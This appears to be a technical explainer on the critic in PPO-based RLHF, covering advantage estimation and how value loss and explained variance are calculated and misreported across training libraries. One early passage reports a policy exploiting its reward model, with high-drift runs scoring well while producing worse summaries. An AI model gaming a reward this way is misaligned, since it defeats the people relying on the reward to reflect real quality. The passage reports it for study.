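# Critic Value Loss and Explained Variance in PPO-Based RLHF

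## What the critic does when PPO trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. One such algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO later became the core algorithm of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, according to NVIDIA's guide to its training library, *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*.

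PPO trains an extra network, called the critic or value model, alongside the language model. The critic reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward that the finished response will earn. Training software commonly logs two measures of the critic's accuracy. The value loss is the critic's training error, and the explained variance compares the spread of its errors with the spread of the rewards. What a bad reading on either measure means for the language model depends on how PPO uses the predictions.

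### From prompt to policy update

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts and divide RLHF into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written examples. Then people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model $r_\phi$ on those choices by minimizing

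$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Only the difference between the two scores enters this loss, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues shift it until the human-written summaries average zero.

The third step is the reinforcement learning. The language model in training, now called the policy, samples a response to a prompt, and the reward model gives the whole response a single score. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, supplies a measure of how far the policy has drifted, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions over responses. The quantity to maximize is the score minus a penalty for drift:

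$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy can learn to exploit it. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a one-billion-parameter model, the divergence climbed to about 50 and 85. Those runs earned higher reward than the others, but GPT models used as judges preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries were missing spaces between words.

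Much recent training replaces the reward model's learned score with a verifiable reward, for which a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns pass or fail. PPO can work with either, but the critic's prediction problem is different. When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with no penalty, the expected reward from a given point is the probability that the policy will succeed from there, which is between 0 and 1. A learned score has no such bounds. The lowest and highest validation scores from Huang and colleagues' smallest reward models averaged about −5.5 and 8.3 across four training runs, and their largest reward models reached nearly 12. Verifiable-reward recipes also tend to drop the KL penalty; NVIDIA's example configuration for math problems sets it to zero.

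### Tokens as decisions

PPO comes from a field where an agent acts, sees a new situation and acts again, and text generation fits this pattern token by token. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token written before position $t$. The action $a_t$ is the next token, which the policy picks with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. Appending that token gives the next state. (An agent that calls tools also finds the tools' output in its state, though the policy did not choose those tokens.) If position $t$ carries reward $r_t$ and the response ends at position $T$, the return is the sum from $t$ onward,

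$$G_t=\sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}r_j .$$

A discount $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. RLHF practitioners almost always set $\gamma$ to 1, because the score applies to the whole response and, as Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, there is no principled reason to count some tokens less for their position. He expects discounting may matter again for agents that take separate steps.

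The true value of a state, $V^\pi(s_t)$, is the average return over many continuations by the current policy. The advantage of a token is the average return after writing it, minus the true value before it. Since appending a token involves no further chance, a token with no reward of its own has the advantage

$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t)=V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t).$$

If a policy solves a problem in 40% of its continuations from some point, and in 70% after writing a particular next token, that token's advantage is 0.3. Measuring these percentages during training would take many continuations from every prefix, so the critic estimates them instead. It outputs one number, $V_\phi(s_t)$, for each position in a single pass over the response. In NVIDIA's library, the critic has the same architecture as the policy, except that it outputs a scalar instead of a next-token distribution.

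The advantages then weight the policy update. For each sampled token the update follows $\hat A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, where the hat marks an estimate: a positive $\hat A_t$ makes the token more likely in that context, a negative one less likely. Rollouts are expensive, so PPO may take several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of new to old probabilities, $\rho_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)$, and maximizes

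$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing a gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. A token whose probability has moved the wrong way still gets its full gradient. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the update.

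### From values to advantages

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) turns the critic's predictions into advantages. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t),$$

which is positive when things look better after the token than before it. They then add up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

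$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The value after the last token counts as zero. At $\lambda=0$ only the immediate surprise remains. At $\lambda=1$ with $\gamma=1$ every surprise has full weight, and the sum telescopes, because each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{j=t}^{T}\big(r_j+V_\phi(s_{j+1})-V_\phi(s_j)\big)=\sum_{j=t}^{T}r_j-V_\phi(s_t).$$

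If the only reward is a final score $R$, this simplifies to $R-V_\phi(s_t)$, the response's score minus the critic's prediction of it at $s_t$.

The KL penalty complicates the picture slightly, because many implementations spread it over the tokens. Each position then carries the reward $-\beta k_t$, where $k_t=\log\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ is a common one-sample estimate of the drift, and the last position carries the score as well. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$,

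$$\hat A_t=R-\beta\sum_{j=t}^{T}k_j-V_\phi(s_t).$$

At each position, the critic must predict the score minus the drift penalty that the rest of the response will incur. Penalties from earlier tokens are not included, so the target changes from position to position even though the score stays the same.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The response has five tokens, including the end marker, and the reward model scores it 2.0. The critic's value estimate starts at 1.0, falls slightly after "is", and rises sharply once the right city appears. The KL column uses $\beta = 0.05$ and log-ratios of 0.4, 0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4 for the five tokens.

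| Token | Value before it | $\delta_t$ without KL | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | KL reward | Advantage with KL, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| is | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Canberra | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.19 | −0.05 | 1.12 |
| . | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| end marker | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

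The $\lambda=1$ column is 2.0 minus the value. Software computes the $\lambda=0.95$ column backward from the end marker, using $\hat A_t=\delta_t+0.95\,\hat A_{t+1}$. The advantage is 0.1 at the end marker, 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.195 at the full stop, and 1.0 + 0.95 × 0.195 = 1.185 at "Canberra". For the KL column, the remaining penalties at "Canberra" are 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.08, so the return is 1.92 and the advantage is 1.12.

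At $\lambda=1$, "It" and "is" receive almost as much credit as "Canberra", although the critic's value estimate did not rise when the policy wrote them. Each token's credit includes the effects of everything that happened later, so only an average over many responses can show that "It" made no difference.

### What a wrong prediction does to the gradient

Subtracting $V_\phi(s_t)$ from the return is an instance of a baseline, a number that reduces the noise of the update without changing its average. The reason is short. For any number $b(s)$ that depends only on the prefix,

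$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

Token probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting the same baseline $b(s)$ for every token doesn't change the expected policy gradient. This is true even if $b(s)$ is inaccurate. At $\lambda=1$, PPO's first gradient step on a batch therefore has the same expected direction whether the critic is perfect, bad, or constant.

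A bad critic adds variance to the policy gradient. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly half the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With a baseline of 0.5, tokens from correct responses get weight +0.5 and tokens from wrong ones get −0.5. With a baseline of −9.5, the weights are 10.5 and 9.5, so the update pushes hard toward every sampled response, correct or wrong. The effect of the extra 10 averages out over infinitely many samples, but in a batch of a few hundred it leaves a lot of random noise, which can easily hide the difference between correct and wrong responses.

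Below $\lambda=1$ the guarantee fails. With $\gamma=1$ and a single final reward, the GAE sum rearranges to

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V_\phi(s_{t+l})-V_\phi(s_t).$$

The last term is still a baseline, but the predictions in the middle are not, because those later prefixes contain $a_t$, the token being evaluated. If the critic overrates prefixes that contain some phrase, the update favors that phrase, and more samples do not correct the bias. In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than variance because it can lead training to a poor solution however much data there is. In their locomotion experiments, the bias at $\lambda=0$ was excessive.

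Suppose the critic in the table had failed to recognize the right answer and predicted 0.8 after "Canberra" instead of 1.8. At $\lambda=1$, only the full stop's advantage changes, from 0.2 to 1.2. This is a baseline error, which would have applied equally to any other token the policy might have written there. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage of "Canberra" drops from 1.0 to zero, and the policy no longer learns to prefer the correct city. At $\lambda=0.95$, a common default for language models, the advantage of "Canberra" falls by only 0.05.

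That result is mild in large part because the response is only five tokens long. The final score enters with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. For the first token of a 53-token summary, the maximum length in Huang and colleagues' runs, that weight is $0.95^{52}$, or about 0.07. With 100 tokens still to come it is 0.006, and the critic's own predictions carry nearly all the weight. In long responses at $\lambda=0.95$, the policy therefore learns largely from the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens, and critic errors that would only add noise at $\lambda=1$ bias the direction of the policy update.

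The baseline argument also depends on the critic not having trained on the rollout yet. A critic that had memorized the batch would predict every return perfectly, so the prediction errors and the policy gradient would all be zero. The GAE paper gives this as the reason to update the policy with the old critic. NVIDIA's loop trains the critic before the policy, but it avoids this problem by computing the advantages from the critic's earlier predictions and keeping those advantages fixed.

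### Clipping, normalization and mismatched samplers

The cancellation is exact for a plain policy gradient, but PPO departs from that in several ways. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping doesn't change the gradient, so the cancellation is still exact. On later steps it would still hold for the unclipped ratio, but clipping removes some tokens from the sum. Which tokens it removes depends on the sign of the advantage, and therefore on the critic. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 and the true value before some token is 0.6. An accurate critic gives the token an advantage of +0.4, and PPO raises its probability until the gradient vanishes at a 20% increase. A critic that predicts 1.2 gives it −0.2, so PPO lowers the probability instead, and the gradient vanishes at a 20% decrease. Without clipping, other samples would compensate for this error on average,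 but clipping removes some of their terms.

How much this matters depends on how often a run reuses its data. According to Lambert, language-model developers often take only one gradient step per batch, in which case clipping has no effect. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch, and NVIDIA's example uses the same setting.

Both of those implementations also normalize the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Subtracting the mean can cancel a constant error in the critic's predictions. If the critic predicts 2 too much everywhere and $\lambda$ is 1, all the advantages are 2 too low, and subtracting the mean removes the error exactly. The critic can therefore have a large value loss that doesn't change the policy update. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the update depend on the critic's noise. If accurate advantages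 would have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the critic adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation is about 1.12, and the useful part of the update shrinks by a factor of 2.2.

Large training runs often sample responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the sampler's weights may be a few updates old. The sum above then weights the learner's score gradients by the sampler's probabilities, so it need not be zero. Lambert derives the remaining drift term, which equals the average advantage times the learner's average score gradient under the sampler. A critic that is too high or too low on average shifts the average advantage and so changes this term directly, even at $\lambda=1$. Reweighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities would restore the cancellation, but practitioners usually cap those weights to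 keep them stable, so some drift remains.

### Doing without a critic, and its return

A baseline can also be computed without a network. If the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, their average reward estimates the value of the prompt and can serve as a group baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the best-known method of this kind, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) averages only the other responses, which keeps the gradient unbiased because no response influences its own baseline. If the Canberra response scored 2.0 and three other responses scored 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, its advantage would be 1.0 after subtracting the full group mean, or 1.33 with leave-one-out. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so the full stop gets as much credit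 as the name of the city. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

Group baselines replaced critics in much of the field, especially for reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, this happened because a critic is another large model to hold in memory and because researchers had not established how to train one well from a language model.

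Long agent tasks have since exposed problems with using groups. An agent may take hundreds of turns to fix a bug, and some attempts run far longer than others. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a group must wait for its slowest member, and by then the policy has changed and the finished attempts are stale. Some environments also allow only one attempt. The group average is then that attempt's own reward, so its advantage is always zero. Hou and colleagues went back to a learned critic, a design that Z.ai then used to train its open model GLM-5.2. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the team also switched because it had cut long attempts into pieces that it could not easily average.

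Whether to keep a separate critic is not settled. *SAPO* (2026) keeps learned values but puts them in the same network as the policy, so it needs no separate critic. *SPO++* (2026) and *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) train agents with no critic at all, and *FlashREINFORCE* does so with a single rollout per prompt, a setting that had seemed to require a critic. *Li²SAO* (2026) identifies the errors of an uncalibrated critic early in training as the central difficulty in keeping one. Nearly all of this work uses verifiable rewards on math, coding and tool use, and Hou and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to RLHF outside agent tasks, where responses are shorter.

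## Calculating value loss and explained variance

A critic's value loss and explained variance (EV) are both calculated from the differences between its predictions and the returns, but they can move in opposite directions. Larger rewards or a constant error raise the value loss but do not change EV. Both measures are also affected by how predictable the rollouts are, which depends on the policy and the prompts.

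### The two formulas

Number the response tokens in a batch from 1 to $N$. Let $V_i$ be the critic's prediction before token $i$, and $G_i$ the return from that token onward. The value loss in its plainest form is the mean squared error,

$$L_V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(V_i-G_i)^2 .$$

Explained variance compares the spread of the errors with the spread of the returns:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)} .$$

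Exact predictions give an EV of 1. A critic that outputs the same number everywhere gets 0, because subtracting a constant from the returns doesn't change their variance. EV has no lower limit. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, with rewards from automatic tests. One of their critics started with an EV of −33.6, so its errors had 34.6 times the variance of the returns.

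At $\lambda=1$ the advantage is $G_i-V_i$, so $1-\mathrm{EV}$ is the variance of the advantages divided by the variance of the returns. If EV is 0.6, subtracting the critic's predictions removes 60% of the variance of the returns. If EV is negative, subtracting them adds variance, and a constant baseline would do better. *EVPO* (Pan, 2026) uses explained variance to adapt how much training relies on the critic.

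The mean square of any list of numbers is its variance plus the square of its mean. Applied to the errors, with $b$ for the average of $V_i-G_i$, this gives

$$L_V=(1-\mathrm{EV})\,\mathrm{Var}(G)+b^2 .$$

The value loss can rise while explained variance stays the same, either because the returns vary more or because the predictions have all shifted up or down by the same amount.

Multiplying all rewards and predictions by $c$ multiplies the loss by $c^2$ and leaves EV unchanged. NVIDIA's example configuration rescales pass/fail rewards from $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 1]$, which quadruples the loss of an equally good critic. In T1, the reward is the number of passed tests divided by 20. Yang and colleagues decided against dividing by the largest count in each batch, because the critic's target would then change scale from step to step. The value loss would also have changed with that scale, whether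 or not the critic had improved.

With pass/fail rewards of 0 and 1, a constant prediction of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.25, which gives a fixed reference point. Learned reward models have no equivalent reference point, and if their scores are widely spread, a loss of 1 could be a good result.

The constant error $b$ doesn't affect EV. It equals the mean prediction minus the mean return, both of which many libraries log. Errors that vary across prompts do lower EV, even if they average to zero. For example, a critic that predicts too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones may have $b=0$, but its EV still falls.

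### Why a perfect critic has a positive loss

If the policy solves a problem half the time, the true value at the prompt is 0.5. Each attempt returns 0 or 1, so a critic that predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 every time, and no other constant prediction has a lower average squared error.

In general, fix a prefix $s$ and let the policy continue from it many times. The prediction $V_\phi(s)$ stays the same while the return $G$ varies, and

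$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s)-G)^2\mid s\big]=\underbrace{\big(V_\phi(s)-V^\pi(s)\big)^2}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(G\mid s)}_{\text{return noise}} .$$

This follows from writing $V_\phi-G$ as $(V_\phi-V^\pi)+(V^\pi-G)$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because $V_\phi-V^\pi$ is fixed for a given prefix and $V^\pi$ is by definition the average of $G$. A better critic can reduce the prediction error, even to zero, but not the return noise. For a pass/fail reward with success probability $p$, the noise is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.09 at $p=0.9$ or $p=0.1$, and zero for a problem that the policy always or never solves. Return noise remains with a learned reward model because the policy still samples a different response each time.

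The same split applies to the gradient that trains the critic. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) show in *EasyPPO* that, for the critic's last linear layer, the expected squared gradient is proportional to prediction error plus return noise, so noise accounts for a larger share as predictions improve. To check this, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on automatically scored coding problems and measured the critic's gradients on 512 responses at each of three checkpoints. Prompts with more variable returns tended to produce larger gradients, and the pattern was stronger at the later checkpoints.

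A value loss that has stopped falling can therefore mean either that the critic has stopped learning or that it has learned nearly everything there is to learn and only noise is left.

The decomposition holds only for returns the critic hasn't trained on yet, because memorizing a batch can push the loss below the noise level.

### The highest explained variance a critic can reach

Return noise also limits EV. Averaging over prefixes, the variance of the returns splits into the variance of the true values and the average noise:

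$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathrm{Var}\big(V^\pi(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid s)\big].$$

The variance of the errors splits the same way, into $\mathrm{Var}(V^\pi-V_\phi)$ plus the same average noise. Substituting both into the definition of EV cancels the noise in the numerator:

$$\mathrm{EV}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V^\pi)-\mathrm{Var}(V^\pi-V_\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V^\pi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)} .$$

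At the prompt, the critic can only explain differences between prompts, so the highest attainable explained variance is the variance of the true values across prompts divided by the variance of the returns.

If a policy succeeds 90% of the time on half of its prompts and 10% of the time on the other half, its average return is 0.5 and its returns have variance 0.25. The true values are each 0.4 from the average, so their variance is 0.16. The noise variance is 0.09 on every prompt. A perfect critic therefore has a loss of 0.09 and an EV of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Other critics on the same prompts compare as follows.

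| Critic | Prediction on easy / hard prompts | Value loss | EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Too high by 0.3 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Overconfident | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Constant at the average | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Constant at zero | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.73 | −1.92 |

Adding 0.3 to every prediction doubles the loss, because $b^2$ is also 0.09, but doesn't change EV. At $\lambda=1$, normalizing the advantages would cancel this constant error. The overconfident critic treats a 10% chance of failure as zero, but its loss and EV are hard to tell from the perfect critic's.

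An EV of 0.5 could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on the ceiling. Runs that sample several responses per prompt can estimate the ceiling. The variance of the returns across a prompt's responses, calculated with $n-1$ in the denominator, estimates the noise for that prompt. One minus the ratio of the average of these variances to the total variance of the returns then estimates the ceiling. With 16 prompts in a batch the estimate will be rough, because the spread of the true values is hard to measure from so few prompts. Averaging both variances over many batches before dividing helps. A run with one response per prompt, like T1, would need extra samples.

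The ceiling calculated above applies to predictions at the prompt. It is usually higher later in a response, because some tokens have already been sampled and less of the outcome is left to chance. An EV computed over all tokens mixes these positions, so it can exceed the prompt's ceiling even when nothing is wrong.

A high EV may also reflect facts that have little to do with the policy's choices. The median task in T1 has 4 tests and the largest has about 35, so the policy can earn at most 0.2 on the median task and about 1.75 on the largest. A critic that only guessed the number of tests from the task description would explain some of the variance. The production run's EV settled between 0.71 and 0.86, and some of that probably comes from differences in the number of tests.

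### Explained variance when most prompts are solved

As training succeeds, the returns become more alike, and EV can fall even if the critic stays perfect. The next table shows two equal groups of prompts over a hypothetical run. Its last column gives the EV of a critic whose errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Stage | Success rates | Variance of returns | Loss of a perfect critic | Highest EV | EV with small errors |
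|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% / 1% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Middle | 90% / 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Late | 99% / 95% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.01 | −0.07 |

The perfect critic's loss triples between the early and middle stages. Its EV drops from 0.64 to 0.01 between the middle and late stages, because the two groups now differ by only four percentage points and nearly all the remaining variance is luck. Small errors that have almost no effect on EV in the middle stage make it negative in the early and late stages. It would be a mistake to read the late drop in EV as a sign of a broken critic, or the falling loss as a sign of learning.

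If all returns are equal, $\mathrm{Var}(G)$ is zero and EV is undefined. The *Quickstart* for verl, a widely used open-source training library, includes a log where this happens. A small model is learning grade-school math with a pass/fail reward. At step 1, every score was 0, and every return was 0 to the three decimals shown. EV is undefined for this batch, but the value loss of 18.472 still shows that the critic's predictions, which ranged from −16 to 11, were far off. Since no response did better than any other, the advantages could only come from the critic's errors, yet they ranged from −2.6 to 2.7 after normalization.

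A logger should record EV as missing for such a batch. Adding a small constant to the denominator would avoid the division by zero but produce an enormous negative number whose size depends on the constant. Some software also limits the range of EV. RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library, replaces anything below −1 with −1, so a critic whose EV improved from −33.6 to −5 would show as a flat line.

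### Choosing the tokens, predictions and returns

Two programs can apply the same formulas to the same rollouts and get different results if they count different tokens, record the predictions at different times, or include different terms in the return.

Most implementations weight every token equally, so longer responses count for more. verl does this by default, and Zhou and colleagues do it too. Suppose the policy solves half of its problems and its failed attempts are twice as long as its successful ones. Only a third of the tokens then carry a return of 1, and the variance of the returns is 0.22 over tokens instead of 0.25 over responses. If the policy later starts to write longer failures, both metrics change even if the success rate stays the same.

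The alternative is to average within each response and then across responses. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) uses a similar method for a model that learns when to call tools. Its critic makes predictions only where a tool call begins or ends, and the loss for each rollout is the average over those points. Giving each response equal weight can bias the critic when length depends on the outcome. In the example with long failures, each token of a failed response gets half the weight of a token in a successful one. This includes the first token, where the critic's only input is the prompt. The prediction that minimizes the weighted loss there is 2/3, although the true value is 1/2. Token weighting doesn't cause this bias, because every response contributes one equally weighted first token.

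Both schemes provide less data than the token count suggests. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and only a final reward, all the tokens of a response share one return. A T1 batch has 512 rollouts with roughly 10,000 trained tokens each, so EV is calculated over about five million tokens but only 512 separate returns. Because there are so few returns, jumps in EV between steps are partly sampling noise.

A metric should use the same mask as training, because the mask determines which positions enter the sums. If half of the positions in the 90%/10% example were padding with a prediction and return of zero, counting them would halve the perfect critic's loss to 0.045 and raise its EV to 0.76. In multi-turn rollouts, verl's advantage code skips tool output as well as padding.

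Dropping whole responses changes the average return against which the critic is measured. Some recipes, for example, exclude responses that hit the length limit. Suppose the policy finishes 80% of its attempts at a prompt, earns 1 on three quarters of those, and earns 0 on all other attempts, including those cut off. The true value is 0.6, but the average among finished responses is 0.75. A critic that correctly predicts 0.6 therefore appears to underestimate returns on the filtered data. Zhou and colleagues point out that a critic trained on such data learns the filtered average.

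Filtering by outcome can distort EV more. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.ppo* includes an optional step, dynamic sampling, that keeps only groups of responses with varied rewards. In the 90%/10% example with four responses per prompt, this removes every group in which all four attempts succeeded or all four failed. In the remaining groups, the easy prompts succeed 71% of the time and the hard ones 29%. The perfect critic still predicts 0.9 and 0.1, so its EV on these groups is only 0.03. With 16 responses per prompt, fewer groups are removed and the EV is 0.57. Computing EV before the filter measures the critic against the policy's actual success rates.

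Value loss and explained variance (EV) also depend on when the predictions are recorded. Values recorded before the update come from a critic that hasn't trained on these rollouts, so they measure prediction. The value loss is usually computed during the update, when the critic has already taken some steps on the batch. With several passes over the same data, as in NVIDIA's example, the later passes measure how well the critic fits returns it has already trained on. In the log in verl's *Quickstart*, the average prediction at step 1 was −2.280 before the update and 1.038 during it, while the correct value was 0 throughout. If the EV and the loss use predictions from different times, they won't satisfy the equation that links them.

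Even before an update, the critic may have already trained on the batch's prompts. In Zhou and colleagues' coding runs, each batch has 16 prompts from a pool of 200, so each problem recurs about every 12 or 13 updates. By update 200, the critic has trained on each problem about 16 times and could have memorized its usual score. This helps while training continues on those prompts, but it is little evidence that the critic can predict returns on new ones. That can be tested on a small set of held-out prompts, for which the current policy writes responses and on which the critic never trains. Each test needs returns from new responses, because the true values change whenever the policy does.

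Libraries also define the return differently. A common method, which verl uses, adds the critic's old predictions back to the GAE advantages. The sum equals the observed return at $\lambda=1$, but at lower $\lambda$ it is a bootstrapped target, so EV partly compares the critic with itself.

The return may also include the KL penalty, though verl leaves it out of the reward by default. Including it can raise EV for reasons unrelated to response quality. Suppose every prompt has a 50% success rate and the partial response gives no further information about success, so even a perfect critic has an EV of 0. Suppose also that all responses have equal length and the remaining KL penalty falls linearly from 1 at the first token to 0 at the last. Including this penalty raises the variance of the returns from 0.25 to about 0.333, and the critic can predict all of the added variance from token position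 alone. EV rises to 0.083/0.333 = 0.25, although the critic still can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Logging EV for the score alone alongside EV for the full return would reveal this, provided each is calculated using predictions of that same quantity.

### Combining results from several devices

Large runs split each batch across many processors. Yang and colleagues calculate both variances across all processors before dividing, because averaging the EV values from each processor gives a biased result.

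The 90%/10% example shows the problem in its extreme form when all the easy prompts are on one device and all the hard ones are on another. All prompts on the same device then have the same true value, so a perfect critic has a local EV of 0 on each device and an average of 0, while the pooled EV is 0.64. Each local calculation leaves out the difference between the devices, which in this case is all that the critic could explain. Assigning prompts randomly reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it. The denominator is also unreliable on devices with few rollouts. If nearly every response on such a device succeeded, its EV can be very negative and drag down the whole average.

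Training software may split a very long response across devices. If a device holds tokens from only one response, and those tokens all share one return, the variance of returns on that device is zero and the local EV is undefined.

The remedy is cheap. Each device sends its number of unmasked tokens, along with the sums of $G$, $G^2$, $e$ and $e^2$, where $e=G-V$. After adding these up over devices,

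$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\frac{\sum G^2}{n}-\Big(\frac{\sum G}{n}\Big)^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(e)=\frac{\sum e^2}{n}-\Big(\frac{\sum e}{n}\Big)^2,$$

and a single division gives EV. The sums need high numerical precision, since a large average return with a small spread means subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The same totals also give the mean squared error, $\sum e^2/n$, and the constant error, $-\sum e/n$.

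Plain averaging is a common default. verl's *[FR] Better metric reduction utility* (2025), a feature request, describes a function that averages every metric over devices and batches, and notes that this is wrong for some metrics. verl's current metric code can take a sum, mean, minimum or maximum, but it still averages sums and means over devices. Averaging over devices is harmless if the quantity is already a correctly weighted mean, but it gives the wrong result for a ratio such as EV unless the program has pooled the variances beforehand.

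Averaging value loss across devices can give the wrong error per token when the devices process different numbers of tokens. If one device has 9,000 tokens with a mean squared error of 0.2 and another has 1,000 tokens with an error of 0.1, the error per token is 0.19, but the average of the two devices is 0.15. The loss function in verl accepts the batch's total token count to avoid this problem, and otherwise divides by the local count. Yang and colleagues report that dividing a different per-token metric by the number of small batches, instead of the number of tokens, inflated it a thousandfold.

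### What the libraries log

Papers and libraries differ on whether the value loss includes a factor of one half, which some add to cancel the 2 that appears when differentiating a square. Zhou and colleagues include it, while Yang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues do not. The perfect critic in the 90%/10% example would have a loss of 0.045 with the factor and 0.09 without it.

| Library | Value loss in the log | Factor of ½ | Explained variance in the log |
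|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | `loss/value_avg` | Probably | Not among the documented metrics |
| verl | `critic/vf_loss` | Yes | `critic/vf_explained_var` |
| NeMo RL | `critic/loss` | Yes, times an adjustable scale | `critic/explained_var` |

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for its training library, TRL, describes `loss/value_avg` as the difference between the predicted value and the actual reward, without giving a formula. The evidence that TRL's value loss includes a factor of one half is indirect, because it comes from verl, whose value loss function has the factor and was copied from TRL, according to a comment in the code. An older version of TRL logged explained variance as `ppo/val/var_explained`, according to earlier Hugging Face documentation. The current trainer doesn't list this metric, so anyone following an old tutorial may look for it and not find it.

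ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils* adapts verl's metrics function for another library. The adapted function lists `critic/vf_explained_var` in its description but never calculates it, so users of software derived from verl should check that their logs include it.

In NVIDIA's NeMo RL, the value loss scale is 1.0 by default, but the reference recipe sets it to 0.4 and also stretches the rewards to the range −1 to 1. Stretching the rewards raises the perfect critic's mean squared error from 0.09 to 0.36. The factor of one half then reduces it to 0.18, and the scale of 0.4 reduces it to 0.072. The critic's EV is 0.64 at every stage. Raw value losses from different libraries, or from two recipes in the same library, are therefore comparable only after these factors are undone.

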